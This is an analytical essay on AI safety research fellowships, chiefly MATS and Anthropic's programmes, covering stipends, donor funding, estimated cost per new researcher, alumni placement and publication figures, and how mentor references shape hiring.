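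Anthropic's separate STEM fellowship goes further in this direction. Anthropic advertised it to scientists and engineers with a doctorate or similar experience, who would spend June to September 2026 in its San Francisco office using internal evaluation tools. In one example it gave, a materials scientist finds that Claude reasons badly about when a material stays stable, and builds practice tasks to fix this. According to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*, more than 20 people took part, and Anthropic says their data now informs Claude's training.

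The next round starts in January 2027 and adds Conceptual Reasoning Fellows, from subjects such as philosophy and law, who will write tests and training tasks for questions with no single checkable answer. They and the STEM fellows will get between $100,000 and $167,000 for four months, while an economics and policy fellow starting the same month will get about $80,000. The STEM fellows need a doctorate and professional experience, which explains some of the gap, but Anthropic is also paying them for work it can use directly in its product.

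The case for the wider programme is reasonable. Safety researchers need people who understand large training systems, and a model that plans experiments well or reasons carefully about ethics might help with alignment research. Whether this is a good use of fellowships depends largely on whether one thinks it is safer for Anthropic to have better models. If so, nearly all the tracks help. People who think competition between AI companies is the main danger will object to a capabilities fellowship however well Anthropic runs it.

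Both sides would benefit from separate figures for each track. Anthropic's total of more than 200 fellows doesn't show how many worked in each one, so as the newer tracks grow, it will become a less reliable measure of how many people the programme has brought into safety research.

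## What does a place cost, and who pays?

Anthropic funds its own fellows. The independent programmes rely mostly on donations, so a higher stipend or a longer cohort means fewer places unless donors give more.

### Ten weeks at MATS

For autumn 2026, MATS offered each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for compute. It seems to count four weeks as a month, since it paid a $15,000 stipend for the twelve weeks of the summer. Ten weeks would then come to $12,500 in stipend and up to $20,000 in compute, or at most $32,500 in total. Kidd has said that most fellows use far less than their compute budget.

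MATS hasn't published what it spends on housing, meals, travel, offices and staff for this cohort, but older figures allow a rough estimate. In an appeal on Manifund, a site where people donate to individual projects, MATS put the cost of a fellow at about $35,000, based on summer 2023 and excluding staff time. The stipend was $12,800, leaving about $22,000 for other costs. An extra fellow cost less because MATS was renting the office anyway. MATS later calculated that each extra fellow in winter 2023–24 had cost $22,400, of which about $12,000 was probably stipend, and it expected $24,400 for the next summer.

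The grants for winter 2023–24 give some idea of staff costs. Open Philanthropy gave $732,631 to AI Safety Support, the non-profit that paid the stipends, which is close to the $756,000 that 63 fellows would have received. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*, another $2,641,368 went to BERI, then MATS's legal and financial home. Together, the grants come to about $54,000 per fellow. This is probably too high for a single winter, because the BERI grant may include the year of basic running costs that Open Philanthropy had also agreed to cover for MATS.

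| Item, for ten weeks in autumn 2026 | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $12,500 | Published terms |
| Compute | Up to $20,000 | Published terms |
| Housing, meals, travel, office and events | $10,000 to $22,000 | 2023–24 costs, less the stipend |
| Staff | Up to about $20,000 | 2023–24 grants, less other costs |

A place could cost at most about $75,000 on these figures. If a fellow uses a quarter of the compute, the cost is more likely to be $50,000 to $60,000. Prices have risen since 2024.

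None of this includes the mentor's time. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, put base pay for technical staff at private organisations at $200,000 to $300,000 a year, so 20 hours with a fellow would cost an employer $2,000 to $3,000 in salary. Mentors seem to value their time more highly. Their answers about research management imply a rate of $750 an hour, which would make the same 20 hours worth $15,000.

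For most fellows, the extension costs more than the programme. MATS offers a monthly stipend of $7,680 plus $8,000 a month for compute, so six months could cost $94,000 and twelve months $188,000. The stipend is higher than during the programme, which may be to replace free housing and meals. Earlier extensions cost less. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* records $2,321,550 for the winter 2024–25 cohort's extensions, or about $39,000 each if 60 of the 80 or so fellows stayed on.

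### Anthropic's fellows

| | MATS, ten weeks | MATS, six-month extension | Anthropic, four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $12,500 | $46,080 | About $65,000 |
| Compute budget | $20,000 | $48,000 | About $60,000 |
| Total | $32,500 | $94,080 | About $125,000 |
| Also provided | Housing, meals, travel, office | Mentoring and support | Shared office, benefits |

Ten weeks at MATS plus a six-month extension costs about as much per fellow as four months of the Anthropic fellowship. The difference in pay is smaller than it looks, because an Anthropic fellow in Berkeley pays rent out of the stipend. If housing and the other benefits at MATS are worth $1,000 a week, a MATS fellow gets the equivalent of about $2,250 a week, compared with $3,850 for an Anthropic fellow.

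Anthropic also varies its rate by country. It pays £2,310 a week in Britain and 4,300 Canadian dollars a week in Canada, both worth roughly a fifth less than the American rate at recent exchange rates. Anthropic hasn't published what it spends on staff, offices or its researchers' time, so the full cost of each place is unknown.

### Would fellows come for less?

In summer 2023 the MATS stipend was $40 an hour. MATS later asked its alumni what they would have accepted, and the average answer was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour. That includes the 35% who said they would have come for nothing; the others averaged $3,486 a month. For the following winter, MATS and AI Safety Support cut the rate to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, which would have been enough for 85% of the alumni. Constellation then chose the same rate for its winter programmes.

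MATS later reported that 30% of surveyed alumni would have come without a stipend. It also gave the summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month, which is probably an error, since $40 an hour comes to $6,400 for a 160-hour month.

Paying fellows less leaves money for more places. MATS said the cut let it accept about 18 more fellows that winter. That seems high, because the cut saved $4,000 per fellow over ten weeks, and the total would have paid for nine or ten extra places at $22,400 each. MATS may also have been counting lower pay during the extension. Even nine more places would be a substantial gain in a cohort of 63.

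But the survey only reached people who had already accepted $40 an hour. Anyone who needed more had stayed away, and MATS knew of one person the lower rate had put off. The alumni also knew how useful the programme had been, which applicants can't know. MATS acknowledged both problems, but pointed out that they would arise at any level of pay.

Some alumni who gave low answers explained that they had savings, other funding or a job to go back to, or that they expected to earn little while changing fields. A stipend set for these people would be fine for a recent graduate with no dependants, but much harder to live on for a software engineer with a mortgage or someone who sends money home to their parents. MATS says it wants more experienced researchers and engineers, who usually give up the largest salaries to take part.

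One alumnus would have come without pay but still thought the stipend was useful as a sign that the programme was serious and wanted more than "fresh grads with nothing else to do".

The disagreement depends on how much fellows differ from one another. If 15% of a cohort of 60 would have refused the lower rate, MATS would lose nine of its first choices. It could replace them from the waiting list and still add the extra places, which would work well if the waiting list is nearly as strong. But MATS expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional fellows, and if so, losing one of the nine could matter more than gaining all the extra places. Programmes could avoid some of these losses by paying more only to people with higher costs, much as LawAI pays extra to fellows who relocate.

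MATS has since reversed the cut. The $6,400 a month it announced for January 2027 is $40 an hour again, although $40 buys less than it did in 2023.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has paid for most of MATS since the pilot. The table gives the main grants from the third cohort onwards. Many went to other non-profits that handled part of the work, so the total is easy to underestimate. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* and *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* give details of the 2024 grants. For the extension, the details are in a third party's record, Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*.

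| Purpose | Amount | Recipient | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third cohort, winter 2022–23 | $2,047,268 | BERI | Open Philanthropy |
| Third cohort | $1,538,000 | AI Safety Support | Open Philanthropy |
| London extension | $457,380 | Conjecture, an AI safety company | Open Philanthropy |
| Fourth cohort, summer 2023 | $1,240,840 | AI Safety Support | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS, November 2023 | $2,641,368 | BERI | Good Ventures |
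| Fifth cohort, winter 2023–24 | $732,631 | AI Safety Support | Open Philanthropy |
| Sixth and seventh cohorts, 2024–25 | $2,381,609 | AI Safety Support | Open Philanthropy |
| Sixth and seventh cohorts | $3,382,029 | MATS | Open Philanthropy |
| Extension, October 2024 | $709,567 | AI Safety Support | Longterm Wiki |
| Extensions, winter 2024–25 cohort | $2,321,550 | MATS | Good Ventures |

These add up to about $17.5 million, and the table leaves out a separate grant to BERI for the fourth cohort.

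Funding grew sharply in 2025. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists $20.9 million in cash donations that year, of which about $20.0 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. The next largest donor, BERI, gave $450,000. Reports of a single $23.6 million award to MATS in May 2025 don't match this list, which shows about $4.6 million arriving that month and a further $15.5 million by September. If the $23.6 million figure is right, the funder is probably paying it in instalments.

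The list suggests that MATS was less dependent in 2024, when Coefficient Giving provided $4.0 million of MATS's $6.2 million, or 65%. But another $1.5 million came from BERI, which had received Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS. If all of that $1.5 million came from those grants, Coefficient Giving's share was 89%. Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, a summary of MATS's 2024 tax filing, says that no funder provided half or more of MATS's revenue. That can't be right, because it also gives the largest grant as over $4 million and total revenue as $6.3 million.

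AI companies hire many former fellows but give MATS little directly. MATS values the credits it has received from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI since 2024 at $255,000 in total, enough to cover the full compute budgets of about 13 autumn fellows. The companies contribute more through their researchers' paid time.

Other fellowships depend on the same funder. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) listed $2,344,072 for ERA's AI fellowships in 2025, and it gave PIBBSS more that year than in 2023. Having one large funder makes planning easier and has let several programmes grow at once. But if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, nearly all of them would be affected together and would then be seeking money from the same few remaining donors.

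The funder's opinions also matter while its grants continue. MATS said in its winter 2023–24 review that cohort size depends on funding, which depends partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors. A mentor whose research appeals to nobody at Coefficient Giving is therefore harder to support, whatever MATS's advisers think. Kidd told Manifund donors that money from varied sources allowed "further research diversity". Their donations paid for 8.5 extra fellows that winter, which was useful but couldn't replace the main grants.

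A small funding gap can put a smaller programme at risk. AI Safety Camp is a part-time programme in which teams work on projects with a research lead. During an edition with 130 participants and 26 projects, the organisers warned that it might be the last. One donor had given €5,000 and five others had offered $7,000, but the organisers needed another $21,000 to run even a minimal version the next year, which is less than MATS spent on one extra fellow. They were also running out of personal savings, and they thought the camp would be hard to restart once they had moved on.

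Fellows who want to continue after a programme will also have to find some of their funding elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave grants to 30 MATS fellows from winter 2023–24, is closing, according to a notice posted with *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* on the EA Forum. EA Funds, which runs it, is starting a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. It is not yet clear whether the new fund will support individual fellows in the same way.

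### The cost of one more researcher

The cost of a place is roughly known, but a funder would rather know the cost of adding a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. The most careful published estimate of this is Holton and Yagudin's, for AI Safety Camp. They worked for Arb Research, a consultancy that the camp's organisers had hired to make the estimate. Arb's directors were alumni of the camp.

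The evaluators followed 101 people from three online rounds of the camp. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but published something afterwards, not counting the camp project itself. Removing people who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight, or 7.9% of the 101, and the evaluators settled on a range of 5–10%. They then assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000.

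| Budget | 5% become researchers | 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

The main estimate was $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Most of that range comes from the budget, the only number the organisers could choose. The estimate also assumes that a camp costing five times as much would turn the same share of people into researchers.

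The conversion rate is also uncertain. It assumes the eight people would not have entered the field without the camp, which their publications can't show. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If the camp converted none of the people who didn't answer the survey, the rate would be four in 249, or 1.6%, and the larger budget would come to about $190,000 per researcher.

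Holton and Yagudin compared their result with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for people learning AI safety skills, which averaged $53,000 a year. Even if every such grant produced a researcher who would otherwise have been lost, the camp's cost looked similar or lower. They didn't have comparable data for MATS.

In a comment on the assessment, Kidd argued that MATS shouldn't be judged by conversion, because most of its fellows have already decided on AI safety and MATS tries to make them good researchers sooner. He thought that without MATS they would get a grant, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails. Holton agreed that the costs can't be compared cleanly, since many people attend the camp before MATS and a funder has to decide how to divide money between the two stages.

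The answer depends heavily on which of these views one takes. If a MATS place costs $54,000 and one fellow in ten would otherwise have left the field, each additional researcher costs $540,000. If half would have left, each costs $108,000. On Kidd's view, the answer depends on how much time a fellow saves. Holton and Yagudin put the cost of funding an AI safety researcher for a year at about $80,000, so a MATS place would pay for itself by bringing someone to that level about eight months sooner. It would need to save less time if the research done during the fellowship is worth something, and more if the fellow takes an extension.

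The value of a place to its funder also depends on who pays the researcher afterwards. Holton and Yagudin note that if a company or government hires the fellow, the original funder gets all the later research free. If the same funder has to keep paying, each new researcher competes with established ones for grants. This favours programmes whose alumni get jobs at frontier labs, provided they do safety work there.

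An independent evaluator could produce estimates like these, as GiveWell does for global health charities. Kidd said he would welcome one, but thought it would need people with real expertise in AI safety strategy, whom grant-makers already struggle to hire. He wrote that he would pay for it himself if not for the conflict of interest.

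## What do former fellows go on to do?

The cost of adding a researcher to the field depends on how many fellows stay in it. The best-documented evidence is a 2024 survey of MATS's first four cohorts, which had 72 respondents. When it went out, the earliest alumni had finished about two years before and the latest less than a year before.

Of the former MATS fellows who responded, 49% said they were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are bad). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS combined these groups to report that 78% were in the field, but a salaried researcher and someone living on a grant are in quite different positions. One respondent had applied for safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that they were contributing anything.

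About 39 respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If the same share of all 39 did, about 25 people got jobs this way, fewer than the 35 or so who had an alignment job or internship. The rest of those 35 may have started an organisation or been hired by an employer who already knew them. 46% of respondents said more research collaborators would help them now, and 39% said job recommendations would.

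### The people who didn't answer

A response rate of 46% means there were about 157 alumni, of whom around 85 didn't reply. People with a good job in the field have more reason to fill in the survey than people who have left it. The most cautious approach is to calculate the share of alumni doing alignment work twice, first assuming that none of the 85 were doing it and then that all of them were.

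| | Respondents | Share if no non-respondent did | Share if every non-respondent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment job, internship or independent research | 56 | 36% | 90% |
| Alignment job or internship only | 35 | 22% | 76% |
| Published alignment research | 49 | 31% | 85% |

So the true share in alignment work was between 36% and 90%, though neither end is likely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work in alignment, the overall figure would be about 57%, which seems to me at least as plausible as 78%.

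The survey also recorded people's jobs at only one point in careers that were still changing. Johannes Treutlein, a fellow in summer 2022, wrote a paper with his mentor Evan Hubinger, began a doctorate at CHAI, and joined Anthropic's alignment team in 2024. Thomas Larsen, from the same cohort, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left to found an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, and now works at the AI Futures Project. Both are featured as success stories on MATS's website, so they aren't typical, but a survey six months later could easily have found either of them in a different job.

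### What MATS has claimed since

MATS has since published higher or similar figures about a larger group of people.

| When | Claim | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 78% working on alignment, including independently | 72 respondents from the first four cohorts |
| Autumn 2025 | 80% working on AI safety or security | Alumni who finished before 2025 |
| Winter 2025–26 | About 80% working directly in AI safety or security | "Alumni" |
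| September 2026 | 75% working in AI alignment, transparency and security | "Alumni" |

The last three come from MATS's announcements for its winter 2026 cohort and the following summer's, and from its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. MATS doesn't explain in any of them how it counted. In the comments on the 2024 survey, MATS told a reader that it was separately researching where each former fellow worked, since this was usually public, and would share the results. The later figures probably come from that research. If so, non-response should affect them much less than it affected the survey, though someone still has to decide from a job title whether a person works on safety.

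The results depend heavily on which jobs count, and MATS hasn't published a definition. In 2024 respondents chose their own category, and people on the safety teams of frontier labs generally chose alignment. The wording has since changed from alignment and control to safety and security, and then to the three fields in MATS's current name, Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. The employers listed on its website include Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute, Meta AI and several university groups. It is unclear whether an engineer who trains models at one of the companies would count.

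The 80% is hard to compare with the survey for the same reason. It would have been true of the first four cohorts in 2024 only if about 70 of the 85 non-respondents were in the field, a slightly higher rate than among respondents. That's possible, and some alumni have surely entered the field since, but a broader definition could also have produced the same number.

The drop to 75% is less worrying than it looks because MATS had stopped limiting the claim to people who finished before 2025, and by September 2026 many alumni had only just finished or were still on their extensions.

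Another figure in the autumn 2025 announcement suggests a real change. MATS said the 80% included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, RAND, METR and other organisations. Subtracting the two 2025 cohorts from MATS's total at the time leaves roughly 270 alumni from before 2025, and 80% of those is about 215. On that estimate, nearly everyone MATS counted had an employer, whereas in 2024 more than a third of those in the field were working independently. However, the announcement's list of employers ends with "and more", so the 200 may include some independent researchers.

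MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, about 27% of its roughly 450 alumni at the time. The unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process summarises the results, but its table can't be right. The table puts 94% of one group of 18 fellows at AI safety organisations and 100% of the same group at frontier labs, while the text beneath says that 50–80% or more of respondents work at safety organisations. The analysis warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound.

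### Other fellowships

Most other programmes publish a single percentage or nothing. LASR Labs tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a European programme that aims to place people in AI policy jobs, gives the numbers behind its 70% figure (58 of 83). Anthropic's conversion rate of over 35% is a narrower measure.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, the only attempt to compare programmes, uses 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had been through nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and PIBBSS. About 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Clay acknowledged that his method was rough. He used AI tools to extract the data, had no formal definition of safety work, and told a surprised reader that he had been "eyeballing it a bit".

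The sample probably inflates the figure. It contains only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has gone back to ordinary software work has less reason to mention it. It also includes people who were still fellows, and it isn't clear whether Clay counted them as working in the field.

His figures on repeat fellowships rest on firmer ground, because a profile either lists another fellowship or doesn't.

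| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

One in five ERA fellows went on to another fellowship, about three times the rate at MATS. Clay concluded that ERA may be an earlier step than its reputation suggests. He also thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of all fellows did another programme afterwards. A reader disagreed, arguing that changing careers might take one person three months and another six, and that it would be odd if nobody needed a second round. The true rates of repeat fellowships are likely to be higher, since current fellows haven't had the chance to do another yet and people often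 leave less competitive programmes off their profiles.

Placement figures are also harder to combine when people do more than one fellowship. If someone does ERA, then MATS, and then joins a safety organisation, both programmes can report a success, and a funder who adds up the two lists will count that person twice.

### Papers and forum posts

Of the 72 people who answered the 2024 survey, 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS. The most common form was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. These posts don't have to pass peer review, so the 68% figure doesn't show how many people had produced peer-reviewed work.

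MATS's unsigned analysis *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives more recent figures. It uses a tracker of alumni publications, so the figures don't depend on who replies to a survey. The table separates fellows who stopped after the main programme from those who did an extension.

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
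| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2025 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | Not yet finished |

The figures at the bottom are low mostly because the most recent fellows had little time to publish. The analysis dates from May 2026, weeks after the winter fellows left Berkeley. Fellows who did an extension published more in every cohort. They had extra months to finish, but MATS also chooses who gets an extension, and the people it picks would have been more likely to publish anyway.

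Citations of MATS papers have grown much faster than the number of papers. In autumn 2025 MATS counted over 115 papers with 5,200 citations, and a year later over 220 papers with 19,000. Some of the growth comes from older papers gathering citations as the field grows. One example is Nina Panickssery's work as a fellow in 2023 on steering Llama 2, a Meta language model, by adjusting its internal activity. The work won an award at a leading language-technology conference. She later joined Anthropic and has mentored MATS fellows.

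### Apollo Research, Timaeus and the other start-ups

MATS said in autumn 2025 that 10% of alumni from before 2025 had co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups. That would be about 27 people and fewer start-ups, since most have more than one founder. A few months later, MATS gave the figure as "around 10%" of alumni, without saying when they had finished or whether the start-ups were still active. Either recent fellows were founding organisations at the same rate as people who had had years to do so, or MATS worded the later claim less carefully.

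Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research has a doctorate in machine learning and was in Hubinger's stream in winter 2022–23. On MATS's website he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that it's hard to find people with a similar research agenda whom you also like working with. At MATS he could watch others work for months and see how good they were before anyone had to commit.

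Jesse Hoogland also worked in Hubinger's stream that winter. He became interested in how a model's internal structure develops during training, and helped to organise two conferences on the subject. These led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability, which Timaeus exists to pursue. The founder who described Timaeus in the survey was much more cautious than Hobbhahn about MATS's influence, calling it "very hard to say". They thought that something like the agenda would probably have appeared anyway, and guessed that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year.

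The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Hobbhahn was describing a team and the Timaeus founder was describing an idea. A particular group of people might never have met, but other researchers were already interested in the mathematics behind the idea. It is consistent to think that without MATS Timaeus would not exist but developmental interpretability still would, perhaps at a university.

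Other founders in the survey gave mixed answers. The Cadenza Labs founder thought that probably no version of it would have existed without MATS. The respondent from PRISM Eval, which tests models by attacking them automatically, ticked "possibly no version" and also said that MATS had sped the company up by more than six months. One of PRISM Eval's founders, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, has since moved on to start another company, so it matters whether MATS counts only active start-ups.

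MATS's list of start-ups also includes Simplex, whose founder, Adam Shai, came through PIBBSS. Someone else involved in Simplex may have been at MATS, but two programmes can each take full credit for the same start-up, just as they can for the same fellow.

### Do fellowships supply the frontier labs?

By 2023, MATS's leaders had publicly answered criticism of programmes like theirs. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) lists the main complaints, including that the programmes produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs for, and that they drove AI progress by "encouraging talent that ends up furthering capabilities", meaning the general abilities of AI models.

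One worry is that money donated to make AI safer could end up helping frontier labs recruit people to make it more powerful. A lab that hires a former fellow, perhaps one its own staff mentored, decides what they work on, which may not be safety.

The 2024 survey suggests that few fellows went into capabilities work. MATS's statistics count one respondent, or 1.4%, corrected from an initial five, or 7%. Two of the five hadn't completed the programme in the period the survey covered, and another two replied in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics. If the late replies count, three people remain. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which runs the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Another described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third was at a start-up incubator working on companies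 meant to improve AI safety, which doesn't sound like capabilities work.

Three out of 74 would be 4.1%. MATS argued that this figure would be misleading because it left out other alumni who had also replied late. That's fair, but the 85 people who never replied are a bigger problem, because an alumnus who had left safety for a pretraining team might well ignore a survey about alignment careers.

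Other estimates are higher. Clay thought about 30 of his 647 people, or 4.5%, were at frontier labs outside the safety teams. A MATS staff member has since said that alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles by eight to one in MATS's longer-term career data. That implies that about 11% of alumni in these two kinds of role work on capabilities, several times the share in the survey.

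The simplest defence is that the labs' own safety teams need people too, because the labs are building powerful models anyway and someone has to test them to find out what goes wrong. One survey respondent was about to pause a doctorate to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, which deliberately trains models to misbehave so that researchers can study how it happens. The respondent hoped the results would influence safety policy at Anthropic and elsewhere.

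Kidd's account on The Cognitive Revolution only partly supports the case for working inside a frontier lab. He said that plenty of excellent interpretability research uses openly available models a step behind the best, so it doesn't require a job at a lab. But he thought research on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one did need ever more capable models. The case for lab work is therefore much stronger for some subjects than for others, and interpretability has been one of the most popular at MATS.

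Kidd also said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer. Safety researchers wanted it as a way to steer models, but it also made models far more useful and helped start the commercial race that followed ChatGPT. Kidd was undecided about whether it had done more good than harm. If he is right that safety and capabilities work can't be separated, counting alumni on safety teams and on pretraining teams doesn't show much about how far they speed up AI, since someone on a safety team may speed it up more than someone on a pretraining team.

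Another argument is that one more person makes less difference to capabilities than to safety, because far more people already work on capabilities. The MATS staff member thought that a programme would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, and that one for every ten was also a reasonable view. A ratio of eight safety researchers to one capabilities researcher is well above break-even on either figure.

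I don't think this fully answers the critics. The calculation is about typical researchers, but MATS expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional fellows. If one of them found a much cheaper way to train models, the harm could outweigh a lot of ordinary safety work. People who think the main danger is running out of time would also reject the exchange rate, because extra safety researchers don't make up for the time lost to faster progress.

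In a survey at the winter 2023–24 careers fair, fellows were most interested in working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One reader of MATS's review suspected that most fellows could do more good at METR, at a government AI safety institute or by starting something new, but accepted that a lab's alignment team was the best place for some.

### Alumni who said MATS set them back

The 2024 survey also asked people whether MATS had worsened any of the outcomes they reported. Many simply said no. MATS published seven other answers but didn't say how many of these it received in total.

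Some complaints were minor. One person thought the research proposal and a five-minute talk had taken quite a bit of time from research. Another had slightly strained relations with their doctoral supervisor by leaving to do something unrelated. A third had gone in 2023 and wished they had waited until 2024, by which time they had learned more machine learning at ARENA, because having already been a fellow might hurt their chances if they applied again.

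Two others named what they had given up. One would probably have spent the time learning to code, though they thought it came out about even. Another had left a job as a machine-learning engineer, where the technical problems were harder, and thought they might have become a better engineer by staying. (Anyone who worries about fellowships feeding capabilities might count that as a point in MATS's favour, depending on what the old job was.)

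The remaining two are more serious. One alumnus said that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. The other called the experience slightly negative. It had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, and they had become less interested and involved, although they didn't think this was only MATS's fault. People who felt that way were probably among the least likely to answer the survey.

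## How did fellowships become a hiring filter?

When a fellow leaves MATS with a paper and a mentor's reference, employers probably care more about the reference. In late 2025, hiring managers told MATS that working with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who has, gives them much better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications.

John Teichman, who conducted the 23 interviews for MATS, presented the results as impressions, with few counts, and he spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. MATS also has a stake in the conclusion, since it runs the largest fellowship. But the employers' reasoning is easy to follow, and other sources support parts of it.

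### Why a reference counts for so much

Employers have too few supervisors. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said people at OpenAI were managing 10 to 20 others, and he believed someone on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Giving 18 people half an hour each per week takes nine hours. A new hire who needs help every day takes time from the other 17, so employers want people who can work almost independently from the start.

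Some employers would rather leave a post empty than fill it with the wrong person, according to applicants in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. A recruiter had calls with applicants who couldn't talk about the experience on their CVs. Another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well.

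A mentor sees things that don't appear on a CV. Tomasz's mentor knows that he spent eight days tidying code to avoid reporting a null result, and knows whether he did it again. An interviewer would find out only if Tomasz brought it up.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and ten of them could do it with little supervision. Eight of the ten pass an interview, but so do 24 of the other 90, so only a quarter of those who pass are suitable. Now suppose mentors had watched all 100 do research for three months and would recommend the same eight but only four of the others. Two thirds of those recommended would be suitable. The numbers are invented, but they show why an employer that needs to avoid a bad hire would wait for a mentor's recommendation.

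No employer could watch 100 people work for three months. A fellowship selects its fellows and then does some of this observation for employers, usually with a donor's money.

Employers told MATS that ordinary academic references are of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They trusted judgements from AI safety researchers whose standards they knew. Mentors in a small field have a reason to be honest, because if they oversell a weak fellow to a colleague, that colleague will probably discount their next recommendation.

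Employers may not always have relied on references this much. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), by Carson Jones, yams (a pseudonym) and others at MATS, expressed more confidence in written evidence. If two postdocs had spent equally long in academia and published work of similar quality, it treated the one with many more papers as the better experimenter. It also favored the faster of two people with the same coding score.

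The difference between 2024 and 2025 may come partly from the questions, since Jones and colleagues discussed how to spot talent and Teichman asked how employers hire. But applicants can now also use AI to polish a CV or cheat on a test. In summer 2026, 393 applicants to MATS took an optional test of research taste. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026), part of MATS's unsigned analysis of its selection process, reports that applicants caught misusing AI got high scores. The streams didn't rank them, but anyone who cheated undetected would have looked like a strong applicant.

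Google DeepMind did not ask for a fellowship or a reference in a 2026 notice describing its safety team's hiring process. Applicants send a CV and are encouraged to add a short note on why they want the job. Those who pass have a short screening interview, then about four longer ones, then meetings with possible teams. This public description doesn't show how much a colleague's opinion counts in practice.

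The same team encourages its members to advise outside researchers, and it reported that many of the people they advised now work full time in safety, some at Google DeepMind but many at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. A good fellow can take a mentor's reference to a competitor, so an employer that supplies mentors can't keep what it learns about fellows to itself. Google DeepMind presents this as an investment in the field.

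### Which researchers employers wanted

For the 2024 report, MATS held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Connectors turn theoretical ideas about AI risk into new lines of research. Amplifiers know enough about research to contribute to it, but are best at managing people and projects.

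| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators | First choice of frontier labs' safety teams and of small organisations | Still strongly preferred for technical research |
| Amplifiers | First choice of organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Demand growing, especially in governance |
| Connectors | Few organisations wanted to hire one | Most technical organisations expected them to become more valuable within two years |

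In 2024 the labs had a long backlog of experiments, and most small organisations already had a founder with a plan. When MATS asked one interviewee about hiring another person with big ideas, the interviewee said there were plenty "who don't actually have very good ideas". Organisations seemed to need managers once they reached about 20 people.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the team's most important hires. A contributor to the report replied that each manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so an employer can need managers urgently and still need far fewer of them than Iterators. The exchange suggests that the ranking for labs is a poor guide to any one team's needs.

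Another reader compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious problem for fellowships designed around employers' answers. Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland went on to start organisations, and few employers in 2024 would have asked for more people like them. By late 2025 MATS accepted that people who set new research agendas may be more valuable to the field than the extra people employers were asking for to work on existing ones.

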